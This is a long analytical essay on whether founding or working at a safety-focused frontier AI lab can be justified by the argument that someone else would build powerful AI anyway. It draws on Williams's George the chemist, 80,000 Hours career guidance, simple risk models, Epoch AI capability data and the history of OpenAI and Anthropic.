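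An employee who joins an existing lab is closer to George. The company will exist whether or not she applies, and somebody else will probably fill the post if she doesn't. But she may still speed up the work. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, published by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, Koehler (2023) judges that the vast majority of roles at these companies probably accelerate AI, including roles outside research and engineering. An engineer hired because she is better than the other candidates is George's opposite, since the work will go faster with her than with the person who would otherwise have been hired.

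A safety researcher has more in common with Nathaniel Borenstein than with the chemist. Borenstein, a pacifist, wrote in 1989 that a bug in a NATO training system might leave the word "SIMULATION" on the screen when it should have disappeared, so that someone would be wrong about what it was safe to type. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong quotes him and asks whether he was obliged to set his pacifism aside and help correct the problem. If he helped, he would make the system less dangerous by doing his job well, without having to work slowly, as the chemist would have to.

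Employees can also reverse their decision more easily than founders can, because a founder's company will go on competing after she leaves. 80,000 Hours thinks some of these roles are the best option for some people and that others might be extremely harmful, so anyone who takes one should be willing to leave. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* gives examples of people who left OpenAI and went on influencing AI from outside, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, a former policy researcher who co-wrote the forecast AI 2027.

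### Product

A chemical weapon does harm when it works as intended, whereas AI that works as intended could do a great deal of good. A catastrophe would come from an accident or misuse. This difference matters to anyone who thinks it is worse to aim at harm than to cause it as a side effect.

80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* gives rough numbers for the difference. If a job causes serious harm of a kind people normally think wrong, 80,000 Hours' impression is that many philosophers would want the benefits to be about 100 times larger than the harm. More consequentialist philosophers might accept 10 times, and stricter ones might require over 1,000. If the harm is only a side effect, benefits two to five times larger may be enough. The guide also includes weapons development in a tentative list of jobs that probably do too much harm to justify. By this standard, a lab has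 a much easier case to make than George.

But the lab loses much of this advantage if it also argues that powerful AI is coming anyway, because then most of the benefits are coming anyway too, and it cannot take credit for them. MacAskill makes the same correction when estimating how much good Sophie does as a charity doctor. The lab can still take credit for benefits that arrive sooner or spread more widely because of it, but if it makes them arrive sooner, it has probably sped up the dangers as well.

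A general technology can also have military uses. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate* says Anthropic has shifted from internal research and cautious demonstrations towards commercialising its models for Amazon and the military. A chemist with George's objections might want to know how military customers use the models before deciding that an AI lab was a more acceptable employer.

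### Commitment

George opposes the work he would be doing, but the founders of a safety-focused lab may not oppose theirs, and may regard making AI safe as the most important thing they will ever do. One test of whether the integrity objection applies to them is whether they would build powerful AI if nobody else were going to.

If the people running a safety-focused lab would build advanced AI even without a rival, then building it expresses their convictions, much as a committed utilitarian's choice expresses his. The integrity objection has little force against them, but they also don't need the "better us than them" argument. If they would build it only because other people are doing so, they are doing something they would rather nobody did. That is close to the position of George, Williams's chemist, and Williams's complaint that other people's projects determine what the agent does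 applies to them too.

Anthropic's published view falls between these. The company has said that a wiser civilisation would develop AI more cautiously, which suggests that it does not object to the technology itself and that any conflict with its convictions would be over the pace and the commercial pressure. The integrity objection would then apply to particular decisions, such as releasing a model early because a rival is about to release one. Even then, the founders would have to care very deeply about caution for the objection to apply, because Williams did not object to utilitarians outweighing an ordinary preference.

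The founders' enthusiasm creates another problem for them. The older chemist can trust George to go slowly, even unsupervised, because George dislikes the work. People who have always wanted to build powerful AI, and who think they are the right people to do it, have no such reluctance, so they may be closer in temperament to the rival.

### Risk and consent

Jim's case is easier than George's partly because the prisoners beg Jim to accept. MacAskill thinks the worst-off people in the world would likewise all ask Sophie to take her job at the oil company if they knew enough about her choice. He accepts that this reasoning fails when taking a job changes who gets harmed, because then some people suffer who would otherwise have been safe.

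A lab's defenders might claim hypothetical consent of this kind, arguing that if powerful AI is coming, any sensible person would want a careful company among those building it. But a new lab will almost certainly change who gets harmed. If it makes the technology arrive sooner, or someone misuses its model in a way that would not otherwise have been possible, some of the victims will be people who would have been better off without the lab. George probably has the same difficulty, since the weapons he worked on might kill different people from those his rival's would have killed.

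Also, few people have actually consented to the risk from AI. 80,000 Hours gives two examples of people who agreed to take a risk, a friend who loses money at poker and a patient who knows that treatment may go wrong. Anthropic's investors are in a similar position, because the company warns them in its prospectus that AI could be catastrophic. People who haven't consented can't opt out of a risk to the whole of humanity. The future victims of George's weapons can't opt out either, but there would presumably be fewer of them.

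If the careful lab stays out, its rivals will go on imposing risks on people without asking them. The lack of consent therefore counts against every developer, and a defender can fairly say that abstaining would not secure people's consent. But a lab that abstains is not itself imposing the risk. This difference matters only if people are specially responsible for what they themselves do, and Williams and the utilitarians disagree about that.

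### Evidence

George relies on his colleague's word about the rival. Williams deliberately leaves aside how much a person must find out before he can claim to know what would happen if he refused.

This is one of the hardest questions for a lab, because its founder has to predict what several rivals will do over many years and how careful her own company will be once it has investors, customers and a large staff. George has much less to predict. He knows that he dislikes the work now, and he will probably still dislike it in a few years.

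MacAskill discusses a similar problem for philanthropists in lucrative jobs, who may pick up their colleagues' values and end up keeping the money. He suggests that they declare their intentions publicly, so that changing course would be embarrassing, or even sign a legally binding deed. Anthropic's 2023 plan to make public safety commitments was a similar remedy. But embarrassment is weak enforcement when a company could lose billions of dollars and its place at the frontier by keeping a promise.

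He also suggests trying a lucrative career for a year or two to see how great the risks are, because it is fairly easy to go back. An AI researcher can do this by joining a lab, but a founder can't, because starting a lab already creates another competitor.

80,000 Hours warns that when an action's benefits look unusually large, the estimate is probably too high. Every estimate contains some error, and the plan that looks best among many is likely to be one whose errors happened to be favourable. The warning seems to apply strongly to a plan to protect humanity by building the technology that endangers it, because that plan depends on a very large estimated benefit.

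Saunders likes to think he would have followed Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who resigned from the Manhattan Project once it was clear that Hitler would not get the atomic bomb. A lab that relies on the "better us than them" argument ought to be just as willing to stop if the evidence about its rivals changes, but it would have trouble recognising when that had happened. Rotblat had one enemy to watch, whereas an AI company has several competitors and can nearly always find one that looks less careful than itself.

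### Private gain

George would benefit from taking the job, since his family needs the money. If he persuaded himself that taking it was a public service, his friends might forgive him, but they would have reason to wonder about his motives.

The founders and employees of a lab also benefit, and how they are paid matters as well as how much. George's salary would presumably be the same whether the research went quickly or slowly, but shares in an AI company gain value if the company succeeds, so they reward the zeal that George is supposed to lack.

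In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains his decision to join the company. A commenter asks why he is comfortable taking equity when his work might lead him to conclude that further training or deployment is unsafe. The commenter argues that a basic precaution would be to make sure he would not lose huge sums by reaching that conclusion. The commenter accepts that AI affects so much of the stock market that it is hard to avoid any financial interest, but thinks staff have much more influence over the value of their own company.

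80,000 Hours advises special caution when someone stands to gain from a harmful course of action, and it counts influence and status as gains. A lab's founders argue that they need influence to do good, but many people would enjoy having it anyway, so it is hard even for the founders to know which reason motivates them.

A founder's own estimate of the good she is doing deserves less trust than an estimate from someone with no shares, though she can gain from the lab's argument and still be right. The same caution applies to critics who have built a reputation on opposing the labs.

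### Candour

Talanker's (2021) version of the story, *George the Chemist*, adds that the older colleague advises George not to publicise his opposition, so that the laboratory will choose him over someone more eager.

Talanker considers what George would then be doing sabotage, and defends it. Professional codes of ethics already require people to put safety ahead of pressure from employers. Chemical and biological weapons endanger whole communities, so secretly sabotaging the research amounts to preventing a disaster. He thinks consequentialists should regard the sabotage as a professional duty, and so should deontologists, who believe some duties hold regardless of results. He thinks this holds even if George has to deceive his employer and then conceal the deception.

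If Talanker is right, George can take the job without really joining the enterprise, because he would be working against it from the inside. Williams never mentions this option. It removes some of the threat to George's integrity, though he would have to lie at work every day. It also answers the worry about zeal, since a saboteur would work more slowly than even a reluctant chemist.

A lab has no employer to sabotage, and it does not need to lie to enter the field. Anthropic has described the dangers of its own work to the public and to its investors. This openness counts in its favour, especially on Calhoun's account of integrity. But a laboratory would be unlikely to hire a chemist who announced that he planned to work slowly, so Anthropic's openness may also be a sign that investors do not expect the warnings to cost them much money.

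Acting openly also sets an example. Williams notes that people tend to think they may do what someone else has already done, and that how strongly they think so depends on how public the act is and on the person's standing. He sets this effect aside for George, whose role isn't public enough for it to matter. 80,000 Hours similarly warns that taking a harmful job makes it more acceptable for others to take one, and that they probably won't use the position for good. It expects the effect to be greatest when the person is doing something unusual and has a large platform. Both were true of a company founded to make AI safe by building it, and anyone who starts the next lab can give the same reason without being as careful.

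## Whether someone else would have built it anyway

A careful lab can take a careless rival's place and still make the other labs hurry. A small model shows how these effects combine, but it is only an illustration because nobody has measured its inputs.

### A model of entry

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe depends on which company leads when AI becomes powerful enough to cause one. Let p be the chance if a careless rival leads, s the chance if the safety-focused lab leads, and q the amount by which entering the race raises the lab's chance of leading. Taking the rival's place would lower the risk from p to s, so the added chance of doing so reduces the risk by q(p − s) on average.

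Entry has two other effects. Other developers may use the lab's safety research or adopt its better norms, and b is the overall risk this removes. Competition from the lab may also make the race faster, and a is the overall risk this adds. Entry lowers the total risk only if

q(p − s) + b > a

If p = 20%, s = 15%, q = 25% and b = 1 percentage point, replacing the rival removes 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 points of risk. Adding b brings the total to 2.25 points, so entry helps only if the faster race adds less risk than that. If the lab is barely more careful than its rival, with s = 19%, the limit falls to 1.25 points, of which b accounts for 1. Even if such a lab were certain to lead, replacing the rival would remove only one point of risk.

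| Chance of catastrophe if the lab leads (s) | Risk removed by replacing the rival | Limit on the risk added by a faster race | Risk the lab itself creates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5 points | 3.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 15% | 1.25 points | 2.25 points | 3.75 points |
| 19% | 0.25 points | 1.25 points | 4.75 points |

The last column assumes that the lab has no chance of leading if it stays out, so its own contribution is q × s.

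The right value for p is the risk from whichever company the lab would displace. If Anthropic's success comes mainly at the expense of Google DeepMind, then p should be the risk from Google DeepMind, not from the most reckless developer imaginable. Founding a lab may also change p. Defenders of the labs point out that if everyone who worries about AI stays out of the industry, the people left building it will be less careful on average. But Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and if they had been making OpenAI more careful, their departure made a rival more dangerous.

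The formula doesn't account for who causes the harm, which is Williams's complaint. When s is 15%, replacing the rival lowers the total risk from 20% to 18.75%, but 3.75 points of the remaining risk now come from the lab, which would have created none by staying out. When s is 19%, the lab creates nineteen times as much risk as the net reduction it achieves. Jim's ratio is the reverse, since he would kill one person and there would be nineteen fewer deaths.

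Someone can give weight to this difference without refusing every trade. By 80,000 Hours' rough guide for side effects, benefits of two to five times the harm may be enough. With s at 15%, the lab removes 6 points of risk (5 that the rival would have created and 1 through b), which is 1.6 times the 3.75 points it creates. A utilitarian would accept any ratio above one, but this one falls short of two even if the race doesn't speed up. To reach two, s would have to be 12% or lower.

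### How quickly rivals catch up

The gap between p and s depends on how careful the labs have been, which needs separate evidence. The evidence on q and a starts with how easily one developer can replace another. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In a 2026 data insight, it found that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's lead in early 2024. Since then the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

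Some of those changes may have been a company overtaking its own earlier model. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro scored 150.5 in October 2025, just above the 150.0 of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August. But models from different companies have also scored very close to each other. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 161.0, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had scored 161.3 in April. Epoch AI gives both an uncertainty range of roughly 158 to 170. If Anthropic had never released Fable 5, the best score available that month would have been the same.

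Developers outside the leading group are not far behind either. Many release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In May 2026, Edwards and Emberson reported for Epoch AI that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a gap of three months and 7 points. The lag seems longer for some dangerous skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

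These figures suggest that a single lab can't now delay a capability for long by declining to release it. That supports premise 1, but it also makes being at the front less useful. If a careful lab needs a lead of several months to test a model properly, a typical lead of seven weeks is too short, so the lab could often be first and still have little freedom to slow down.

Neither the changes of lead nor the lag of open models shows what rivals would have done if the lab had never existed. The lag measures how long developers took to match a result after somebody else had achieved it. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which compares models on a set of programming tests called WeirdML, gives two examples. An open model, Llama-3-405B, took more than a year to match GPT-4. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which worked through problems at length before answering,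 and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek produced the first really capable open model of that kind. In both cases the developers already knew that the result was possible. The four-month lag doesn't show whether, without o1-preview, DeepSeek would have built its model on the same date, built it a year later, or put its money into something else.

The changes of lead are ambiguous in a different way. The lead would change often if the companies were replaceable, in the sense that each would have reached the same point alone, but also if they were pushing one another to move faster than they otherwise would have. A critic can point out that a safety-focused lab's model ended GPT-4's long lead and began the period of rapid turnover, although another company might have overtaken GPT-4 a few weeks later.

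### Whether rivals would slow down

Holden Karnofsky argues that a careful lab would do little to slow the race by leaving it. He made the argument in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025. Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Open Philanthropy, and served on OpenAI's board for four years before joining Anthropic in early 2025. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and says he is not a neutral party.

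Karnofsky rejects the view, held by many people worried about AI, that every developer would prefer to go slowly but hurries to keep up with the others. If that were true, he says, a company that raced would be part of the problem, much like someone who drops litter. But he thinks too many developers do not believe in the risks or do not care about them, and would not slow down even if others did. If Anthropic dropped out, they would welcome the news, since they would have a better chance of winning and an easier time recruiting. He also sees little correlation between his own choice and theirs.

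The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI would slow down if Anthropic left and they felt less competitive pressure. Karnofsky replied that AI progress would slow, mostly because some people now working on capabilities would stop. If everyone who shares his view of the dangers stayed away from AI companies, he expected "a slight slowing down, but not a large slowing down". He would welcome slower progress, all else equal, but he thought their absence would do more harm than good.

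In terms of the model, he thinks a is small for a lab that already exists and comes mostly from the lab's own work rather than its effect on rivals. He bases his view of rivals' attitudes on what he knows of how people at the big companies talk in different settings. He is well placed to know this, but outsiders can't check it.

Karnofsky's evidence that rivals want to race does not show how fast they would race without Anthropic. A company with no wish to slow down may still go faster when a competitor is about to overtake it. Even executives who thought talk of catastrophe was nonsense might spend another month testing a model if they expected no rival release that month. The rivals' speed matters because critics, as Wiblin reports, worry that racing offsets Anthropic's useful research "significantly or entirely".

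Critics of the labs also doubt that AI researchers are as replaceable as Karnofsky suggests. In online debates with the labs' defenders, some argue that a few people made the key advances, often by pursuing ideas that were unpopular until they worked. They doubt that someone else would have had the same success a month later if Alec Radford had not worked on the first GPT models at OpenAI. They make a similar argument about o1, saying that many researchers had been experimenting with similar training methods, but other companies put vast resources into them only after OpenAI had shown what they could do.

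One of these critics guesses that powerful AI would arrive five to ten years later if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stopped. This differs from Karnofsky's case, because most people at those companies may not share his worries and so would not leave with him. Five to ten years also seems too long an estimate for 2026, because Chinese developers were only about seven months behind. They could presumably keep going, even if more slowly, unless they depend very heavily on the leaders' discoveries. A long delay would have been more likely when only two or three organisations were trying to build powerful AI.

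The critics also argue that a large lab's departure could affect the race even if other companies immediately hired its staff. If Anthropic closed a business worth billions because it thought the work might kill everyone, the public and employees of other labs might take the danger much more seriously. Asked what would make him halt development if he ran an AI company, Karnofsky said that in uncertain cases he would want to know what stopping could achieve. An announcement might create the political will for regulation, he said, or rivals might laugh and carry on.

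### The years before the race was crowded

Karnofsky is mainly describing the industry as it was in 2025. His interviewer suggested that withdrawal might have mattered more in 2019, when the leaders of the main labs were more worried about AI, and he partly agreed. He said the departure of people like him ten years earlier would have caused a bigger slowdown, though still a moderate one. He thought others would soon have noticed what AI could do, and that some people who claimed to want a slowdown didn't really want one.

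80,000 Hours also records him arguing that a delay was worth less then, because hardly anyone was using the time to reduce the risk. This is a serious point about a, because speeding up AI adds risk only if people would have done something useful with the lost time, and researchers can learn more about dangerous behaviour from models that show it. But governments also need time to write laws, and a new field needs time to train people, so the earlier years may have been more valuable than they looked to those working on AI then.

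In *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate*, a critical history of the company, Remmelt Ellen argues that safety-minded researchers sped up AI. Most of his evidence comes from before Anthropic existed. Four future Anthropic co-founders, Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish, were among the OpenAI researchers who published the scaling laws paper in 2020. The same circle worked on GPT-3. Ellen says this circle increased training data a hundredfold, model size a thousandfold and computation ten-thousandfold in about three years, and published enough for competitors to follow.

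Ellen argues that nobody else was ready to do this. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind these models, but the company held back from training on huge collections of copyrighted text. Even after GPT-3 appeared, Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI research, could not persuade the company's executives to invest much more in large language models. They did so only after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Ellen also thinks that OpenAI might have run short of computing power if its early results had not helped attract a billion dollars from Microsoft. He guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and he gives Amodei's circle much of the responsibility.

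An Anthropic employee has replied that many of Ellen's factual claims are wrong, and "a few years" is only a guess. But Google's example is better evidence about premise 1 than any measure of how fast followers catch up, because it shows what a capable rival did before it felt pressure to follow. Google had the invention, the money and the staff, but it waited. It might not have waited much longer, since cheaper computing would have made large models easier for other companies to try. Still, its hesitation suggests that the people who said the technology was coming anyway partly determined when it came.

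Ellen describes two other reasons that Amodei's circle gave at the time. The first was that a lead would give it time to make the most capable models safe before anyone released them. But Amodei controlled only the research, and OpenAI then sold access to GPT-3 sooner than he wanted. The second was to avoid what researchers call a hardware overhang. If computer chips keep improving while nobody trains large models, someone may later use all the accumulated computing power at once, causing a sudden jump in AI progress. On this view, building larger models early makes progress more gradual and gives society more time to adjust.

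Ellen objects that anyone racing to build AI could say the same. He adds that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later sought huge investments in new chip factories, which would increase the available computing power. The overhang argument works best if chips improve at the same rate whether or not anyone is building large models. If the success of large models leads companies to make more AI chips, building early also adds to the supply of computing power, so using up the overhang offsets less of the added risk.

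Anthropic trained the first Claude and held it back, but OpenAI released ChatGPT only months later, in November 2022, so Anthropic delayed the boom in chatbots by a few months at most. This is a small test, but it supports the claim that one lab's restraint changes little once another lab is nearly ready. Ellen also accepts that Anthropic's first commercial models were not major advances on existing models, so his case against the founders is stronger for their years at OpenAI than for Anthropic's first products.

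How replaceable someone is also depends on their role. An early investor in Anthropic argues that well-known founders have no trouble raising money, so venture capitalists would have funded the company if he had declined. This is plausible, and it suggests that his contribution to the race was small. But it doesn't show that other founders would have started a similar company.

Karnofsky and Ellen are talking about different years, so both could be largely right. Some of the people who now say leaving would achieve little helped create the crowded race that makes that claim true. Premise 1 therefore gives a lab a better reason to stay in 2026 than it gave researchers to scale up models in 2019, or to found another company in 2021.

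### Whether other labs copied the safety practices

A lab can reduce risk in ways other than replacing a rival, and Karnofsky puts more weight on those. He hopes Anthropic will develop safety measures and make them cheap enough for competitors to adopt. Anthropic can also attract talented people by being responsible, which would press other companies to become more responsible too. And it can publish evidence about how its models behave, which would be useful even if no rival copied its practices.

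The clearest example of copying is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's policy linking what its models can do to the safeguards they require. Karnofsky says he developed the general idea in 2023 with the researcher Paul Christiano and METR, an organisation that tests AI models. None of them worked for Anthropic at the time. They had noticed that AI companies wanted to look responsible and might make voluntary commitments. Anthropic announced its policy that September. The British government asked leading companies to describe their own policies for scaling responsibly before its AI Safety Summit later that year, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published versions.

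The names of these policies vary, and OpenAI calls its version a Preparedness Framework. By July 2025, almost all AI companies had something of this kind, according to Karnofsky's interviewer. Karnofsky mentioned that even xAI, the company behind Grok, had one. He also said that most prospective AI regulation borrowed heavily from the policies' practices and language.

The practice did spread, but it is less clear how much credit Anthropic deserves. Outsiders designed the policy, a government asked for it, and several companies already wanted something like it. Anthropic probably made the idea more credible by showing that a frontier company would adopt it. But the argument that someone else would have built the dangerous models anyway may also apply to publishing the first safety policy.

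A lab can also copy a policy without copying the safeguards. 80,000 Hours has some evidence that the RSP changed what Anthropic did. Karnofsky recalls that after Anthropic adopted it, the security team said it needed more staff to meet the requirements, and got them. He also credits the policy with making the company prioritize Constitutional Classifiers, a system that makes it harder for users to trick a model into giving dangerous help. But his examples are all from Anthropic, and b depends on what happened elsewhere.

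Ellen thinks the spread of these policies may have made matters worse. He says Anthropic promoted them to American and British officials as good enough for now, and that this delayed stricter rules. Some policy specialists were worried enough to travel abroad to argue against them. Karnofsky sees the policies as a prototype that lets regulators learn what works, though he calls the regulatory environment very disappointing. New laws borrow language from the policies, but it is unclear whether the policies made regulation stronger. Without the companies' example, those laws might not have existed, or they might have been stricter. If they would have been stricter, b could be negative.

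His interviewer also objected that even if several companies adopt good practices, the outcome may depend on the worst one. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon, for example, can look for the AI model with the weakest safeguards. The model of entry assumes that the leader determines the risk, so if a careless company behind the leader can cause the catastrophe, replacing the leader accomplishes much less than q(p − s). Karnofsky largely agrees that Anthropic would make little difference if none of its practices spread to other companies. But he thinks partial spread is worth a lot, because the side with most of the resources usually wins. His example is the police, who face many constraints that criminals don't, yet most countries still have fairly good rule of law. He accepts that biological weapons might be an exception.

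Some security measures help even if only a few labs adopt them, while others need nearly every lab to take part. Karnofsky gives the example of ten companies with similarly capable models. If three of them make their models impossible to steal, a hostile government will steal from one of the other seven, so the world gains very little. If the same three protect their models from sabotage while attackers corrupt the other seven, the world has three trustworthy systems instead of none. A safety-focused lab can therefore do some good by protecting its own models from sabotage, even if its competitors don't protect theirs.

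Reinforcement learning from human feedback may be the technique that has spread most widely. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Christiano, Amodei and others published early work on it in 2017. Karnofsky counts it among the methods meant to stop AI from doing things nobody intended, but acknowledges that some people see its popularity as a sign that it is really a commercial innovation. Ellen argues that it sped up the race by helping to make GPT models usable enough to sell.

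Both descriptions seem accurate, since a model that does what people ask is safer in some ways and also a better product. This makes it hard to increase b without increasing a. Karnofsky's strategy depends on competitors adopting Anthropic's safety measures, and they will be quickest to adopt the ones that also help them sell models. Constitutional Classifiers are less likely to speed up the race, but a careless rival also has less reason to copy them.

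## When every developer gives the same reason

OpenAI's founders used the "better us than them" argument about six years before Anthropic existed, and they were worried about Google. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If AI was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email, which appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, also suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". The technology would belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit, and the people working on it would be rewarded much as they would at a start-up. Musk replied that this was "probably worth a conversation", according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from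 2016*. Altman and Musk announced OpenAI that December.

### From Google to OpenAI to Anthropic

The founders' case was at first more about who would control AI than about who would be careful with it. In June 2015 Altman described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment". He called this the "distributed" version of the future and thought it the safest (Internal Tech Emails, *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*). Musk feared that DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, would win the race with what he called a "one mind to rule the world" philosophy. The founders also made some plans for safety. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI later published, Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent to release, though not to build, any technology that might endanger humanity.

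People still dispute what motivated the founders. Altman was writing to a rich man whose help he wanted, so his emails show which reasons he expected to persuade Musk, and perhaps not all of his own. Musk sued in 2024, alleging that OpenAI had strayed from its mission and become beholden to Microsoft. OpenAI answered that he was lashing out after failing to make it part of Tesla, his car company. According to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024), OpenAI published emails in which he had backed its fundraising. Musk had written, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." As a nonprofit, OpenAI raised less than $45 million from him and a little over $90 million from everyone else. Even if both men were sincere in 2015, an alternative to Google needed money on Google's scale, and that need pushed OpenAI towards investors.

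Anthropic's founders then fell out with OpenAI's executives and left. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that the disagreement was about how to develop AI responsibly. He denied that he had left because of the Microsoft deal or because he objected to selling products. He said that arguing with someone else's vision was unproductive, so it was better to pursue his own with people he trusted.

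OpenAI also complained, in a post that Fortune quotes, that Musk "started a competitor", referring to xAI, which he launched in 2023. He said at the time that he would pause work on very advanced AI if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic, so xAI would build it. Ilya Sutskever, one of the OpenAI co-founders who signed the post, left in 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence. Within nine years of OpenAI's founding as the alternative to Google, its own founders and staff were starting competing companies.

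American developers also make the argument about China. Altman wrote in the *Washington Post* in 2024 that either the United States and its allies would shape AI or authoritarian governments would. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, published the same year, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage by scaling up quickly and limiting their adversaries' access to chips. Chinese competition makes it more plausible that AI will be developed whoever abstains, since no American company can stop Chinese developers by closing. But it is no reason to prefer a careful American lab to a careless one, because either could keep America ahead. A safety-focused lab still has to explain why it should be the American lab at the frontier. Chinese developers can make the same argument about America.

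### Bad acts that draw out others

Bernard Williams described this pattern decades earlier in *Utilitarianism*, a chapter of his book *Morality* (Williams 1993, first published in 1972). He argues that utilitarians are always justified in doing the least bad thing that will prevent something worse, including something worse that another person would do. The act itself may be fairly nasty. Others may then have reason to pre-empt them in turn, and the result can end up worse, by utilitarian standards, than if nobody had started.

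Williams compares this to Gresham's law, the principle that bad money drives out good. People who have both sound and debased coins of the same face value spend the debased ones and hoard the sound ones, until only debased coins circulate. Similarly, the bad acts of bad people lead better people to do things that would be wrong in better circumstances. *Williams 的倫理學* (2014), a Chinese-language blog post about the book, adds the example of nuclear weapons. It would be best if nobody had them and worst if only a tyrant did. Decent governments therefore arm first, and everyone ends up with a nuclear balance that is better than tyranny but worse than disarmament.

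The history of AI fits this quite well. OpenAI's founders wanted to keep Google from developing advanced AI first. If Remmelt Ellen is right that Google held back until OpenAI released ChatGPT, the founders gave Google a reason to hurry.

A utilitarian can answer that a sensible calculation would include escalation, like any other consequence. That is a good reply for whoever moves first, but it helps much less once several competitors are already moving, because each then has little effect on the escalation. Venkatesh, in *Utilitarianism and the Social Nature of Persons*, describes how Chuck Prince, the chief executive of Citigroup, faced this problem before the financial crisis of 2007–8. The bank had stayed out of the boom in securities backed by American mortgages, and its profits and share price fell behind those of its rivals. From 2005 Prince expanded the business rapidly. While the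 music was playing, he said, "you got to get up and dance." Had he refused, Citigroup would have kept losing ground, or someone else would have taken his job and expanded the business instead.

Everyone would be safer if everyone followed a general rule against building dangerous AI, but such a rule has problems with or without exceptions. A rule with no exceptions would keep a careful lab out even when its absence would be a disaster. If the rule lets a lab build whenever somebody worse would otherwise do so, every lab that believes it is the careful one can follow the rule and keep building. Venkatesh finds the same difficulty in rules for George. The more such a rule allows for the difference one person makes, the less it does to prevent the outcome it was meant to prevent.

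### Two labs that would both rather stop

A small example shows why careful people can end up in a race none of them wants. Suppose two labs each care only about keeping the total risk of catastrophe low. Each makes the following estimates, with itself as "this lab". The numbers are invented and, unlike the earlier model of entry, leave out who leads.

| | Other lab abstains | Other lab builds |
|---|---|---|
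| **This lab abstains** | 1% | 15% |
| **This lab builds** | 10% | 14% |

If the other lab abstains, this lab should abstain too, because building would raise the risk from 1% to 10%. If the other lab builds, this lab should build too, because that lowers the risk from 15% to 14%. Two outcomes are therefore stable, because neither lab can lower the risk by changing its decision alone. Either both labs abstain, with a 1% risk, or both build, with a 14% risk.

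These labs are in what game theorists call an assurance game. Each would gladly stop if it could be sure that the other would, so they need trust or verification more than a change of values. People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, but in that game each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

They also need less assurance than one might expect. Let *r* be the chance that the other lab builds. If this lab abstains, the expected risk in percentage points is 1 × (1 − *r*) + 15*r*, or 1 + 14*r*. If it builds, the expected risk is 10 × (1 − *r*) + 14*r*, or 10 + 4*r*. Building is safer only when *r* is above 90%. At even odds, abstaining gives a risk of 8% and building gives 12%. Building when the other lab would have abstained adds nine points of risk, while abstaining when the other lab builds adds only one, so believing that the other lab will probably build is not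 a good enough reason to build.

Other motives lower the threshold. Suppose a lab values the profits and prestige of building as much as a *v*-point reduction in the risk. It will build when *r* is above (9 − *v*)/10. If *v* is 4, the lab builds when it thinks the other lab is more than 50% likely to build. If *v* is more than 9, it builds regardless of what it expects the other lab to do, and two such labs are in a real prisoner's dilemma.

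The labs' estimates also contradict each other. Each thinks that it would create a 10% risk alone and that its rival would create 15%, so at least one is wrong. In this example, they race because each is convinced that it is the careful one. Suppose the first lab is right about both figures. The second would then do best to abstain whatever the first did, because even joining the first would raise the risk from 10% to 14%. The first lab, knowing this, would abstain too, and the risk would be 1%. More generally, if both labs agreed on the true figures, both could have reason to build only if two competing labs were safer than either one alone. Someone who feared a single company's control of AI might think that, as Altman seems to have done when he called the distributed future the safest, but someone whose main fear is a race presumably wouldn't.

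The example also shows a gap in utilitarianism. If both labs build, each has done the best it can given the other's choice, so a utilitarian who judges each decision separately cannot criticise either, even though the risk is fourteen times what it could have been. Donald Regan's *Utilitarianism and co-operation* tries to close this gap and resolve what earlier writers had taken for a contradiction within utilitarianism. As Venkatesh summarises his answer, each agent should co-operate with whoever else is co-operating to produce the best results possible, given how non-co-operators behave. Two labs that followed this principle and could identify each other would both abstain.

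### Rivals who will not stop

Some people think a lab should abstain even without assurance that others will. If other labs reason much as it does, they will probably reach the same decision, so it should choose the policy it would like all of them to follow. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith considers this argument and rejects it as a reason for Anthropic to shut down alone. Some current and potential developers profess beliefs and intentions suggesting they would refuse to join even a co-ordinated effort to avoid the race. They plan to "charge ahead regardless", so their decisions do not depend on Anthropic's or follow the same reasoning. Carlsmith mentions that a lab might instead follow the policy such people would adopt if they had better intentions, but he finds that less natural.

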